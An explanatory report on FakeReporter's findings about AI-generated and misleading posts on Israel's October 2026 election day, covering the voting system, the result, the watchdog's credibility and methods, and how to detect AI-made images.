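# FakeReporter's report on false and AI-generated posts on Israel's election day, October 2026

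## What happened on Israel's election day, and what did FakeReporter report?

FakeReporter is an Israeli non-governmental group that tracks fake social media accounts and investigates disinformation. On 28 October 2026, the day after Israel's parliamentary election, it published a report on misleading posts that had spread online during the vote. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had shared two of them. One carried a picture of Arab voters crowding a polling station, which FakeReporter traced to an AI image generator. The other claimed that someone was damaging right-wing parties' ballot papers. The report also covered a story about bribes, an online network linked to Iran, and a fake that used the image of Shiri Bibas, an Israeli hostage who died in Gaza.

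Stories about a crumpled slip of paper or a queue outside a polling station mattered because of how Israelis vote and the arithmetic of this election, though outsiders may not see why.

### How Israelis vote

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, has 120 seats, and the whole country forms a single constituency. People vote for a party, not a candidate. Each party submits a ranked list of names before the election, wins seats roughly in proportion to its share of the national vote, and fills them from the top of its list. A party with less than 3.25% of the vote gets no seats.

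Israelis vote on paper. The voter goes to an assigned polling station, shows identification to the polling committee and receives an empty envelope. A tray behind a screen holds a pile of printed ballot slips for each party, marked with that party's letters (Likud, Netanyahu's party, uses three Hebrew letters usually written "Mahal" in English). The voter puts one slip in the envelope and drops the envelope into the ballot box. Rumours of damaged slips are plausible because the piles lie in the open, each voter is alone with them for a moment, and officials may disqualify a slip that somebody has torn or written on.

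The main protection against cheating is that rival parties watch each other. Their representatives sit on each polling-station committee with a secretary who answers to the Central Elections Committee, the body that runs national elections under a Supreme Court justice (in 2026, Noam Sohlberg). Parties can also send observers to check on the committee, but observers are partisans who can film and share what they see, and they can mix the two roles. One video from a polling station in Rahat, a Bedouin city in the south, circulated as evidence of bribery. Zommer (2026) reported in *״טרור הקלפיות״* that observers for Likud and its ally Religious Zionism had supplied it.

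Soldiers, hospital patients and some others vote away from their home polling station. They put their ballot envelope inside a second one marked with their details, so that officials can check that nobody has voted twice. Officials count these double envelopes last, so the totals can keep changing for a day or two after the polls close.

No Israeli party has ever won a 61-seat majority, so every government is a coalition. Israelis therefore talk about elections in terms of blocs, groups of parties that expect to govern together. After the vote, the president consults the parties and asks one member of the Knesset to try to form a government, which needs more votes for it than against it. Sixty-one votes are always enough, but fewer can be enough if some members abstain, and this mattered a good deal in 2026.

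### Netanyahu, Eisenkot and the Arab vote

The election was the first since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Netanyahu, Israel's longest-serving prime minister, led a bloc of Likud, two ultra-Orthodox parties and two far-right parties. His main challenger was Gadi Eisenkot, a former head of the military whose son died fighting in Gaza in 2023. Eisenkot led Yashar, a centrist party, and hoped to govern with former prime minister Naftali Bennett's B'Yachad, Yair Golan's Democrats and Avigdor Liberman's Yisrael Beiteinu. Three days before the vote, polls showed the two blocs about even, according to The Straits Times' *As Israeli election nears, campaign turns ugly* (2026).

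Two lists belonged to neither bloc. Both draw most of their support from Arab citizens, who are about a fifth of Israel's population. One, the Joint List, is an alliance of parties, and its best-known lawmakers include Ahmad Tibi. The other, Ra'am, is led by Mansour Abbas and grew out of Israel's Islamic Movement. In 2021 it became the first independent Arab party to join a governing coalition.

The Knesset has 120 seats, so when more Arab citizens vote, Arab parties tend to win more of them and leave fewer for everyone else. Arab parties held ten seats after the 2022 election, so Netanyahu's bloc needed a little over 55% of the other 110 to reach 61. In 2026 Arab parties won 19, and the bloc would have needed just over 60% of the remaining 101. Turnout explains only part of the increase, since one Arab list fell below the threshold in 2022 and won no seats. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the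 101. At the same rate, it would have won about 58 in a Knesset with ten Arab seats, which is still short of 61. This is a rough estimate, because extra Arab votes might not reduce both blocs' seats equally.

Arab seats helped Eisenkot by making a Netanyahu majority less likely, but several of his allies had promised not to govern with Arab parties or rely on their support. Likud built much of its campaign on the suspicion that they would do so anyway. The Straits Times described Likud billboards that offered the choice "The Right or Palestine" beside the faces of Arab politicians, and clips from Netanyahu's camp in which Jewish opposition leaders pulled off masks to reveal Arab candidates. In July Netanyahu posted an AI-generated video in which Eisenkot turned away from a young man in an "Israel unity" T-shirt and embraced Abbas. Critics said the young man looked like Eisenkot's dead son;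 Likud denied that the resemblance was intended. Eisenkot's side also used AI, in a video for Netanyahu's birthday on 21 October that showed a Hamas fighter sending good wishes from a tunnel.

Israelis had been seeing AI-made political images for months before they voted. Hardly anyone could have mistaken the masks or the birthday greetings for real footage, but the polling-station picture that Netanyahu shared on election day was attached to a news report.

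By then Netanyahu's message was mostly about turnout. In what he called an emergency appeal on X, he told supporters that Arab turnout was higher than usual and turnout on the right was low, and urged them to go out and vote Likud. The claim about Arab turnout had some basis. Tibi also said that turnout in Arab towns was higher than in the past, but that it remained well below turnout in Jewish towns, according to EconoTimes' *Joint List Says Netanyahu Used AI-Generated Image to Portray Arab Turnout* (2026).

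### The result

The count ended on Thursday 29 October. Likud came first, and neither bloc had a majority. These are the Central Elections Committee's figures, as published in i24NEWS's *Israel completes vote count with Netanyahu's bloc short of a majority* (2026):

| Group | Seats by party | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu's bloc | Likud 27, United Torah Judaism 7, Otzma Yehudit 7, Shas 6, Religious Zionism–Zehut 6 | 53 |
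| Opposition bloc | Yashar 21, B'Yachad 12, Democrats 8, Yisrael Beiteinu 7 | 48 |
| Arab parties | Joint List 11, Ra'am 8 | 19 |

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026* (2026) noted that the 19 Arab seats were a record. Likud also did much better than expected. Most television polls before the vote had put Yashar first, and the exit polls on Tuesday night pointed to a clear opposition victory, but the margin shrank as votes were counted. Overnight shifts make it easier to allege fraud. This one favoured Netanyahu, which is hard to reconcile with the fraud stories, since government supporters were prominent among the people spreading them.

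Sohlberg directed the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, to investigate whether foreign entities, potentially including Qatar and Turkey, had sent money into Israel to influence Arab turnout. Abbas denied any connection to the case, and the Shin Bet warned against treating its investigation as an accusation against a whole community. The Central Elections Committee said that the integrity of voting at polling stations had remained intact. Posts about Arab turnout after the election often conflated the allegations of foreign money and forged ballots, which are separate and rest on separate evidence.

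Sixty-seven members of the new Knesset were outside Netanyahu's bloc, but they had not agreed to govern together, so Eisenkot had no assured majority. The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu vs Gadi Eisenkot* (2026) set out two possible votes. If the 48 opposition members voted for a government, Netanyahu's 53 voted against and all 19 Arab members abstained, the government would fail. If Ra'am's eight members joined the 48 and the Joint List abstained, it would pass by 56 to 53, but that required agreements that Bennett and Liberman had opposed during the campaign. Azulay (2026), in *Who will blink first?*, described the problem as three pledges, one of which had to be broken: no Netanyahu, no ultra-Orthodox parties and no Arab parties.

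On 8 November, President Isaac Herzog asked Eisenkot to form a government, after 67 lawmakers had backed Eisenkot and 46 had backed Netanyahu, according to Israel National News' *67 MKs back Eisenkot, 46 back Netanyahu* (2026). On 6 December, three hours before his deadline, Eisenkot told Herzog that he would present a government, which gave him a week to win the Knesset's approval, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot says he can unseat Netanyahu after down-to-wire talks* (2026). Shortly before that announcement, Azulay and Fried (2026) explained in *החרדים דוחים הכרעה, ח"כים בישר מתנגדים לאופציות של איזנקוט* that Eisenkot would need the Joint List to abstain if United Torah Judaism voted against him, so the Arab parties may still decide whether he succeeds.

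### From the eve of the vote to the report

Well before election day, 56.5% of Israelis surveyed expected domestic actors to try to influence the results improperly, and 49.4% expected foreign interference, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Ensuring the Integrity of the 2026 Elections*. During the summer, Netanyahu's supporters circulated an image as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter said the account behind it appeared to belong to an Iranian influence operation (Al-Monitor, 2026).

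The events closest to the vote ran as follows.

- In the last days of the campaign, the Shin Bet said that a foreign influence campaign was targeting the election to sow division, and had fake social media accounts taken down. It consulted the State Attorney's cyber department and the Central Elections Committee. Researchers warned that the riskiest period might come after the polls closed, according to Rad (2026), in *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say*.
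- On Tuesday 27 October, with voting under way, Netanyahu shared two reports from Channel 14, a television channel that supports him. One was about crowds at Arab polling stations and the other about damaged ballot slips.
- Shortly after three that afternoon, the media watchdog The Seventh Eye published an article by Tausig (2026), *נתניהו מביא לשיא את הקמפיין השקרי על "גניבת הבחירות"*, which argued that Channel 14 had spent the campaign preparing the ground for a false claim of a stolen election, and that Netanyahu was now bringing that effort to its peak.
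- The Joint List accused Netanyahu the same afternoon of using a fake image to exaggerate Arab turnout, as reported in Middle East Monitor's *Arab alliance accuses Netanyahu of using fake image to exaggerate voter turnout* (2026). The polls were still open, so the picture met a public challenge while it could still affect somebody's decision to vote.
- That night the exit polls favoured the opposition, and Eisenkot gave what sounded like a victory speech. By the time counting ended, Likud was ahead.
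- On Wednesday 28 October FakeReporter warned on X that government supporters had been sharing claims since the previous day about "illogical" turnout figures in Arab towns, which they took as a sign of forgery, bribery or foreign meddling. The group named Yair Netanyahu, the prime minister's son, as one of the biggest spreaders. It published its report on election-day posts the same day.

### What FakeReporter found

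The fullest press account of the report appeared that evening on the Israeli news site ynet, by Kahan (2026), in *תורים שלא היו, פתקים שלא הושחתו*, a title that means roughly "queues that never were, slips that nobody spoiled". FakeReporter counted more than three million views for the misleading posts together, a view being one display of a post on a screen, and more than two million of those belonged to a single post. Politicians, influencers and media outlets had all helped to spread the material. As Kahan presented them, the findings were these:

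- Netanyahu shared a Channel 14 report of unusual crowding at Arab polling stations, with a picture that supposedly showed masses of voters in the northern city of Sakhnin, and FakeReporter's researchers concluded that an AI image generator had produced the picture.
- Netanyahu shared a second Channel 14 report, illustrated with a crumpled slip, which alleged that somebody was damaging the ballot slips of right-wing parties, while the Central Elections Committee said that it had found no evidence of systematic damage.
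- An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers spread a baseless story that senior figures in Ra'am had brought a truck carrying eight million shekels in cash to hand out to voters in envelopes.
- An account on X revived a claim, already debunked, that Sheikh Muwaffaq Tarif, the spiritual leader of Israel's Druze minority, had told the community to vote Likud, when Tarif had in fact once thanked Netanyahu for helping Druze in Syria.
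- Misleading material made use of the image of Shiri Bibas, whom attackers from Gaza kidnapped with her two small sons on 7 October 2023 and who died in captivity.
- FakeReporter identified network infrastructure that it linked to Iran, and suspected Iranian interference.

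## Who is FakeReporter, and how far can its figures be trusted?

Most of those findings come from FakeReporter, a small organisation. Its investigations have led X to remove networks of fake accounts, which supports its credibility. But two of its founders have a background in liberal activism, and its headline figure of three million views is less reliable than it looks.

### Founders, money and volunteers

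Achiya Schatz and five friends started FakeReporter in 2020. Schatz had been communications director of Breaking the Silence, an organisation that publishes Israeli soldiers' testimony about the army's conduct in the occupied territories, and had watched people attack the group viciously online. He also joined the street protests against Netanyahu in 2020. Another co-founder, Ori Kol, set up Mehazkim. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The basis for democratic discourse in the age of social media* described Mehazkim as Israel's largest "liberal-leaning" media project and digital movement.

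Schatz ran the group for several years. Nir Rozen seems to have taken over before the election campaign. All Israel News' *Watchdog warns foreign-run social media accounts seek to influence Israeli election* quoted Rozen as chief executive, while Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Reuters Institute interview with Schatz, called Schatz a co-founder.

At first the group mainly looked for disinformation by foreign states. According to BuzzFeed's *Online Hate Becomes Real-World Violence In Israel–Palestine* (2021), it had about ten researchers, activists and investigators in May 2021, most of them volunteers, and they had not expected the spread of online hate inside Israel. As Jews and Arabs fought in the streets of several Israeli cities that month, the group began sending threats to the Israeli authorities and reported hundreds of group chats in which people were planning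 violence against Arabs. Foreign networks are still a large part of its work. Schatz told The Jerusalem Post that the group had exposed more than 50 foreign operations in three years, and Feuer (2026), in *Fake Israelis, real danger*, described a report on the subject by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute.

The founders worked without pay for the first year. Since 2021 FakeReporter has relied on grants and donations, including money from the New Israel Fund, a charity that supports liberal and human-rights groups in Israel. According to Sigrid Rausing Trust's *FakeReporter*, the fund also raises money for FakeReporter through its British branch and passes on a grant from a British foundation. FakeReporter gives money to Bodkim, an Israeli fact-checking group.

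Much of the raw material comes from the public, as anyone can report a suspicious post on the group's website. Schatz described the idea in Jewish Independent's *Efforts to reduce fake news* as an attempt to "leverage crowd wisdom". Connecticut Public (2023) reported that by October 2023 more than 3,000 volunteers had access to software for flagging suspect images and videos. Trained researchers then use open sources and forensic analysis to try to establish whether an item is real. They publish their conclusion on the group's social media accounts and report the post to the platform, according to Michigan Public (2023).

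FakeReporter needs its volunteers because a few dozen researchers could never follow everything that Israelis send each other. The volunteers also belong to groups and channels that no outsider would find. But people report what alarms them, so if the volunteers share a political outlook, they will probably notice some lies sooner than others, however carefully the researchers check each one afterwards.

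### Two bot investigations

FakeReporter's work on fake accounts relies more on patterns across many accounts than on public tips about single posts. Two investigations from the campaign show how it argues from these patterns and where its argument is weaker.

The first concerned Ofer Winter, a retired brigadier general who was launching a right-wing party, Amcha Yisrael. Arutz Sheva's *פייק ריפורטר חושף* (2026) reported the findings in late August. On 19 August a journalist posted a teaser video in which Winter gave the time and place of the party's launch. Six of the accounts that replied had never posted before. From then on, about 90 accounts posted 327 messages against Winter on X, 234 of them on the busiest day. More than half of the 327, 175 posts, appeared within one hour, a day after Winter had announced the party.

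That hour alone proves little, because real people also react to news in bursts. According to Ginzburg (2026), in *מהכפשות ברשת ועד איומים*, FakeReporter's own study of hostility towards journalists found that one news event could set off thousands of posts within hours. The case for coordination rests on other details that 90 unconnected people would be unlikely to share. Most of the accounts had AI-generated profile pictures, few followers and few posts. Some had written about almost nothing except Winter since they opened. The accounts used identical or very similar wording to say that Winter was dangerous, that he might join Liberman, and that votes for him would go to waste.

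FakeReporter did not name who ran the accounts. It noted that some of the profiles had earlier promoted Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister and leader of the far-right party Otzma Yehudit. Some of the messages also resembled arguments that right-wing politicians were making openly against Winter's separate run. A rival on the right could have run the operation, but so could a supporter acting independently and using software.

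A month later, FakeReporter described a network of more than 100 fake profiles that promoted Otzma Yehudit and attacked its allies, and linked them to the office of Ofer Rosenbaum, the party's campaign manager, according to Ettinger's *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (2026). The profiles posed as ordinary Israelis and replied in large numbers under posts by or about politicians. Under each post they repeated one or two points in many different wordings, so that readers would think most people agreed. When Bezalel Smotrich, the leader of the Religious Zionist Party, campaigned on Jewish settlement in the Negev and Galilee, the accounts replied that voters were not buying the "bluff". When Channel 14 criticised Ben-Gvir, they compared its staff to mercenaries working for Netanyahu. Under Winter's posts they wrote that any vote for Winter was a vote in the bin, as Ettinger's Hebrew report, *עם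 יותר מ-100 בוטים* (2026), showed.

The evidence for FakeReporter's claims varies in strength. AI-generated profile pictures and repetitive comments are good evidence that the accounts were fake and worked together. Whether AI also wrote the comments is less certain; the researchers said only that the uniform wording raised a reasonable suspicion of it. The evidence for a link to the campaign is the weakest. It consists of the fake profiles' connections to several genuine accounts in the campaign's circle, and their resemblance to an earlier network, but anyone can create an account that follows a campaign manager. Blizovsky (2026), in *לא רק דיפ־פייק*, an article for the Israeli science site Hayadan, accepted that such patterns support a suspicion of organised activity but pointed out that they do not prove who ordered or paid for it.

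It is unclear how Otzma Yehudit or Rosenbaum answered the allegation, so it remains an accusation by one side. Winter's case had no named suspect who could have replied. FakeReporter said it would report all the Winter accounts to X for removal, and X had acted on similar findings before. Removing accounts gives some confirmation that they broke X's rules, but X may not agree with FakeReporter about who was behind them.

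### What the election-day report counted

The report on election-day posts was a collection of cases rather than an investigation of one network. The cases came from at least two platforms, X and Telegram. It is unclear which hours the researchers covered, how many posts they examined, or how they chose which ones to publish.

"Misleading" is a fair word for all the cases, but their faults also differ. Some were outright fabrications, such as the cash truck, while others were claims that went well beyond the evidence, such as the one about damaged slips. The polling-station picture was a fake attached to a claim with some truth in it.

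Kahan also wrote of an "orchestrated" scare campaign about Arab turnout, and of false campaigns meant to intimidate voters and undermine trust in the results. These claims about intention need separate evidence. Coalition lawmakers and friendly broadcasters amplified Netanyahu's post, but politicians often repeat their leader's message without anyone organising it.

Something like three-quarters of the three million views, perhaps more, came from two posts by Prime Minister Netanyahu. One had two million views, leaving roughly a million, or about a third of the total, for everything else. His post about damaged slips took hundreds of thousands of those, according to Kahan. The two-million and three-million figures are both minimums, so the remainder could be somewhat larger or smaller.

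Views are also a weak measure of how many people read the posts. A view registers even if the user doesn't read the post, and one person can add several by coming back or using a second device. Three million views could mean three million people who each saw one post once, or 300,000 people whose screens displayed these posts ten times each. Adding up the views of several posts makes the double counting worse, because somebody who follows Netanyahu probably follows other accounts that shared the same material.

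Some viewers were also not deceived, since some people must have opened the polling-station picture only because the Joint List had challenged it. FakeReporter published its total the next day, so it may include views from after the polls closed, which could not have affected the vote. Even if people saw the posts in time and believed them, a high view count does not show that anyone voted differently, as Blizovsky noted of such material in general.

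All of this suggests that fewer than three million people saw the posts, but private messaging adds viewers that the figure leaves out. When somebody sends a screenshot of a post to a WhatsApp group, X doesn't count the people who see it there, and no outsider can measure how far it spreads. FakeReporter's team wrote about private sharing in *Israel: When the Sirens Sound, Fakes Follow* (2026), an essay for the Institute for War & Peace Reporting. It described how material from anonymous Telegram channels moves quickly into private groups, where people take it as news from friends and family and trust it more. The essay cited an Israel Internet Association estimate that 65% of Israelis use Telegram.

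There is no good way to tell which of these errors is larger. The safest reading is that platforms had displayed the chosen posts at least three million times when the researchers counted. The number of people who saw the claims, in any form, could be well below three million or above it.

View counts can also understate the influence of fake accounts, as the bot investigations show. A fake account with a dozen followers gets few views, but it can still do its job by replying under a popular post. The IWPR essay described this tactic in a foreign network, whose accounts answered well-known Israelis with inflammatory comments and left it to the Israelis to spread them. A ranking by views will therefore favour posts by famous people and may miss small accounts that work together. According to Newsroom America, Schatz told the Reuters Institute that AI now makes it cheap to run "micro-campaigns"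 for narrow audiences, because nobody has to write each message. There could be many such campaigns, and they would still add little to a total like this one.

The larger limit is that a list of chosen cases cannot show how common false posts were. FakeReporter could have published the same list after checking 60 posts or 60,000. The first would suggest that false posts were very common, and the second that they were rare. To estimate how common they were, researchers would need a random sample of what people saw on election day, or at least a record of everything they had examined.

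A regular count can at least show whether deepfakes are becoming more frequent, if the method stays the same from day to day, though not what share of all campaign material they make up. Einhorn (2026), in *לקראת הבחירות*, reported for the fact-checking section of the business newspaper Globes that the number of campaign items identified as deepfakes had jumped to 35 a day and stayed there for three days running in mid-October. Even the Israeli police, who had taken down two domestic networks by the eve of the vote, admitted that they could identify only a fraction of the people behind the manipulation, according to Turgeman (2026), in *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears*. FakeReporter, a charity without police powers, is unlikely to have seen much more.

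### Is FakeReporter impartial?

The argument that FakeReporter is politically biased starts with its donors and founders. NGO Monitor, an Israeli organisation that scrutinises the funding of advocacy groups, has contrasted the New Israel Fund's guidelines, which rule out grants to organisations involved in partisan politics, with the Fund's continued support for groups such as Adalah and Breaking the Silence. This criticism concerns the Fund and does not identify a mistake by FakeReporter. A group can take money from liberal donors and still be right about whether a picture is fake.

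Critics who question FakeReporter's neutrality can also cite Schatz's own words. In an interview by Baz (2023), *ראיון*, for The Seventh Eye, he traced the conspiracy theories about treason on 7 October partly to false campaigns that Israelis had been absorbing for years, including talk of "stolen elections", and said that some of these came from Netanyahu personally. The IWPR essay said that influential "pro-government voices" had amplified content from Iranian and other hostile networks because it hurt their opponents at home, and had not much cared when FakeReporter warned them. These descriptions may well be accurate, but a neutral monitor doesn't usually talk this way about one political side.

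FakeReporter's choice of subject also limits what its figures can show. For its study of attacks on journalists, it analysed more than a million posts and found that hostile talk had risen by 404%. Persico (2026), in *מינון מגל ועד אלי ציפורי*, described the posts as coming from Netanyahu's supporters. A study of one camp can show that its members abuse journalists and that the abuse is growing, but it can't show whether the other camp behaves better.

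FakeReporter presents itself as a civil effort against disinformation and incitement, and its best defence is probably its record. Both bot investigations exposed attacks on people and organisations of the right: Winter, Smotrich and even Channel 14. The group also investigated a Facebook fan page for Naama Lazimi, a lawmaker from the left-wing Democrats, after she became suspicious of it. It concluded that an Iranian operator had created the page, which had attracted thousands of Israelis, according to All Israel News. In the summer, FakeReporter also linked an anti-Netanyahu image to Iran. The image came from an account called "Daniel Omer" and showed the prime minister and his wife surrounded by soldiers, with a caption promising them the fate of the Ceausescus, the Romanian ruling couple shot in 1989. Ifrah (2026) opened *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign,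 experts warn* with that case.

This record is strong evidence against the crude charge that the group only protects the left, but it does not fully rule out a subtler bias towards Netanyahu's opponents. In the bot cases the suspected beneficiary was another right-wing politician, and in the Lazimi and "Daniel Omer" cases the suspected culprit was Iran. The "Daniel Omer" finding also suited Netanyahu's opponents, because it undercut his supporters' complaint of incitement. In none of the four cases was the suspect an Israeli opponent of Netanyahu, so they do not show how FakeReporter would treat one.

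The election-day report has the same gap. All four domestic stories that Kahan described in detail favoured Netanyahu's side over Eisenkot's. The crowded polling station, the damaged slips and the cash truck gave right-wing voters a reason to turn out or to distrust the count, and the Tarif story nudged Druze voters towards Likud. It is less clear whom the Bibas material and the Iran-linked network were meant to help.

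The most widely shared falsehoods that day may really have favoured Netanyahu, whose own account published the two biggest posts, which any honest list would have included. FakeReporter's staff and volunteers may also have been quicker to spot lies from his camp and missed some from the other. Either or both explanations could be true, and testing them would require a sample of election-day posts drawn without regard to party. Without one, the report is much better evidence about the posts it covers than about which side lied more.

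## How did an AI-made picture of Arab voters reach two million views?

The crowd picture probably got most of its two million views because of the account that posted it. After Netanyahu shared Channel 14's report of "unusual loads" at Arab polling stations, Almog Cohen, other coalition members of the Knesset and broadcasters such as Yinon Magal spread his post, according to Kahan.

Magal presents a talk show on Channel 14, so the claim came back to the channel where it started, now with the prime minister's name attached. Someone who followed Channel 14, Netanyahu and Magal could have seen it three times and assumed that each had checked it, though it came from a single report.

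Nobody has established who made the picture. Channel 14 may have published it with the report, in which case Netanyahu's staff may have trusted the channel. Or his staff may have added it themselves, which would mean that somebody there either made a fake or didn't ask where it came from. It is also possible that nobody meant to deceive. Some news sites now routinely use AI pictures as illustrations. EconoTimes, for example, ran its story about the fake under an AI illustration of Netanyahu, with a label in the caption. Channel 14 could have done something similar, and the label could have been lost as people shared the picture. That is a guess, and the picture would still be false, but it is a reason to avoid calling the picture disinformation, which implies an intent to deceive.

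Netanyahu's camp was pushing the same message offline. People drove around Jerusalem in cars with Likud flags, playing the Islamic call to prayer and telling supporters to vote because "Arabs are voting", Cornwell reported for Reuters in *Netanyahu warns of Arab voter surge in Israel's election* (2026). Arab politicians called the tactic racist. A longer copy of the Reuters story, Ya Libnan's *Netanyahu warns of Arab voter surge in Israel’s election* (2026), described a series of posts in which Netanyahu pointed to long queues in Arab communities. In one he warned his supporters that if they did not wake up, they would get "a government of Mansour Abbas and Ahmed Tibi". The emergency appeal on X went further, saying the future of the Jewish state was at stake.

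A picture was useful for this message because a crowd outside a polling station looks like proof, and there was little else to show. Official turnout figures during the day are dry, and the national total doesn't separate Arab towns from Jewish ones.

X counts the views a repost gets towards the original post, so FakeReporter's figure of two million does not show how many views came from Netanyahu's own followers and how many came through Cohen, Magal and the rest.

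An ordinary photograph of a queue, posted by a prime minister on election day with the same warning, might have reached just as many people. Ifigenia Moutzi, a researcher of online disinformation, analysed Israeli election posts from the start of October for *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026) and found that AI-generated content got nearly three times as many likes as other content. But one of the most popular examples was an obvious joke, a video of Eisenkot as a character in the game Grand Theft Auto who steals right-wing votes. People like a joke because it is funny, so the video's popularity is weak evidence about a picture that viewers took for news. Politicians may also use AI mostly for their most provocative posts, which would do well anyway.

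### Sakhnin or Rahat?

Descriptions of the image differ on where the crowd was supposed to be. Kahan put it in Sakhnin, in the Galilee. EconoTimes, citing the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reported that Netanyahu had described the image as a crowd outside a polling station in Rahat, in the Negev desert. The two cities are more than 150 kilometres apart.

The simplest explanation is that there were two posts, and perhaps two pictures. Reuters described a series of posts. Kahan's article first mentions AI "images" that the prime minister had spread, but describes only one. Sky News Arabia's *نتنياهو يستخدم "صورا مزيفة" للتحذير من إقبال الناخبين العرب* (2026) reported that a BBC investigation had found Netanyahu using "fake images" to warn about Arab turnout.

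None of this is conclusive, since journalists often write "images" when they mean one image that appeared in several places. Channel 14 could also have said a picture showed Sakhnin while Netanyahu said the same picture showed Rahat, or one of the news organisations could have confused the two cities.

The Reuters story mentioned women in niqabs, veils that cover the face, among the people waiting to vote. Face veils are uncommon among Arab citizens of Israel outside the Bedouin communities of the Negev, so this detail fits Rahat a little better than Sakhnin. But it is weak evidence, because an image generator prompted for "Arab voters" may well add niqabs wherever the scene is set.

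There were therefore probably two posts, but it is unclear whether they carried different pictures. FakeReporter's verdict and the two million views relate to the Sakhnin post, while the Joint List's complaint on election afternoon, at least as Anadolu reported it, was about Rahat. If the pictures were different, FakeReporter's finding doesn't cover the Rahat picture, and the Joint List didn't directly challenge the one that spread furthest. If they were the same, the posts placed one crowd in two locations, so at least one caption was false, whatever the picture's origin.

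Netanyahu also shared a photograph that was not made with AI. It showed Tibi beside a bus, and Tibi had posted it himself a few days before the election. According to EconoTimes, Netanyahu's post linked the bus to transporting voters and cited reports of long queues in Arab towns.

### How can anyone tell that the picture is AI-made?

FakeReporter expressed no doubt in its verdict on the Sakhnin picture, but Kahan reported the verdict without naming any test that supported it, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Investigators normally rely on several kinds of evidence because any one kind can fail.

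The most familiar way to identify an AI-generated picture is to look for mistakes. In *Image supposedly showing Israeli soldiers taken prisoner by Hezbollah almost certainly AI-generated*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact noticed that one kneeling soldier's foot was far too long and merged into the rocks, another soldier's feet stopped halfway to the toes, and a rifle seemed to have a barrel at each end. In a picture of a crowd, an investigator would look at the hands, the faces in the back rows and any writing on the walls, since generators have often had trouble with lettering.

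But good generators now make fewer mistakes, and people also see mistakes that are not there. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, social media users decided that a video of Netanyahu was fake because he seemed to have six fingers, and therefore that he was dead. *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026) reports that one such post on X got nearly five million views. That is more than FakeReporter counted for all the election-day posts in its report together. The video was real, and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM explained that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm near the little finger. X's own chatbot, Grok, gave users answers that called the footage AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence, even though fact-checkers had already explained the illusion.

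Comparing a picture with the real place can be more reliable. Israeli polling stations are mostly in schools and other public buildings, so an investigator can check whether the doors, windows and street signs match photographs of those buildings in Sakhnin. A clear mismatch would show that the caption was wrong, but not that AI made the picture, because a real photograph from another town wouldn't match either. A tightly framed crowd in front of a blank wall may leave nothing to compare, and a fake could match if somebody had AI add people to a real photograph of the right school.

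If the scene had really happened, somebody else would probably have photographed it from another angle, since rival parties have representatives inside the polling station and hundreds of voters with phones would be standing outside. The picture becomes more suspicious the longer no such photograph appears.

Reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture, or of parts of it, so it works very well when a faker has used existing material. In 2024 Israel Katz, then Israel's foreign minister, posted an image of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah. *Israeli Foreign Minister posted doctored image of Hezbollah chief featuring AI-generated material*, from the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, EBU Spotlight, traced the head to a photograph on the stock-picture site Shutterstock and concluded that somebody had placed it on an AI-generated scene. The search returns nothing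 for a picture that comes entirely from a generator, because there is no original, or for a genuine photograph taken minutes earlier.

Some generators watermark their output. Full Fact described Google's watermark, SynthID, as invisible to people but detectable by software even after changes to the picture's size or quality. A positive result is strong evidence that Google's AI played some part in making the picture, but it does not show how large a part. In an earlier case, a Google spokesperson told Full Fact that the company could not confirm how, or to what degree, somebody had used AI on the image. The watermark might therefore appear on a real photograph with slightly improved lighting as well as on a picture of a wholly invented crowd. A negative result means very little, since the picture could come from another company's generator.

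In October 2025, Netanyahu's office published pictures of Donald Trump with a Nobel Peace Prize that had gone to the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado. EBU Spotlight's *How Netanyahu’s office used Google AI to fabricate a Trump Nobel win* reported that forensic analysis confirmed the use of Google AI. This shows that the office knew how to make such pictures, but it is not evidence that the office made the one of Arab voters.

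Other provenance information is stored in the file rather than in the image itself. It can include which device or program made the picture and whether anyone has edited it. A screenshot doesn't preserve this information, and platforms often remove it when users upload a picture.

Detection software is trained on large numbers of real and AI-made pictures and estimates which kind a new one resembles. *Proof Of Life Or Proof Of AI?*, IBTimes UK's account of the rumours about Netanyahu's death, pointed out that these tools can wrongly flag real photographs. Even a fairly low error rate produces many false warnings when most pictures are real. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-made, and a tool catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of real ones. It will flag 45 AI-made pictures and about 48 real ones, so slightly more than half of its warnings will be wrong. A warning is much more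 reliable when there are already other reasons to doubt the picture.

The BBC also concluded in its investigation that Netanyahu had used fake images, and Sky News Arabia's page linked the story to Sakhnin. Netanyahu and Channel 14 could have answered the accusation fairly easily by naming the photographer or publishing the original file, but apparently neither did. FakeReporter is therefore probably right, though its report would be more persuasive if it had shown its evidence.

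### What the Joint List objected to, and what turnout really was

Netanyahu was addressing his own supporters, who might hurry to vote if they thought that Arabs were turning out in large numbers. The Joint List, which challenged the picture while people were still voting, worried instead that Arab voters might see the crowd, decide that their community had already done its part, and stay at home. Haberler's *Ortak Liste, Netanyahu'yu yapay zekayla üretilmiş sahte görsel paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026), a Turkish report from that afternoon, said the party accused Netanyahu of misleading Arab voters.

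The picture could also have had the opposite effect, since an Arab citizen who saw the prime minister treat Arab voting as an emergency might well have gone to vote out of anger. Before the March 2020 election, Mhajne (2020) argued in *A Netanyahu-Joint List Standoff* that Netanyahu's attempts to discredit the Joint List were energising its supporters.

The picture was false, but Arab turnout does seem to have risen. Tibi acknowledged the rise in his election-day video, in which he urged Arab voters to narrow the remaining gap with Jewish towns and warned that the gap could hurt the result. He had reason to play down the rise, since his party thought that an impression of high Arab turnout would keep some of its voters at home. He and Netanyahu wanted opposite things from their audiences, so their agreement that turnout had risen is some evidence that it did.

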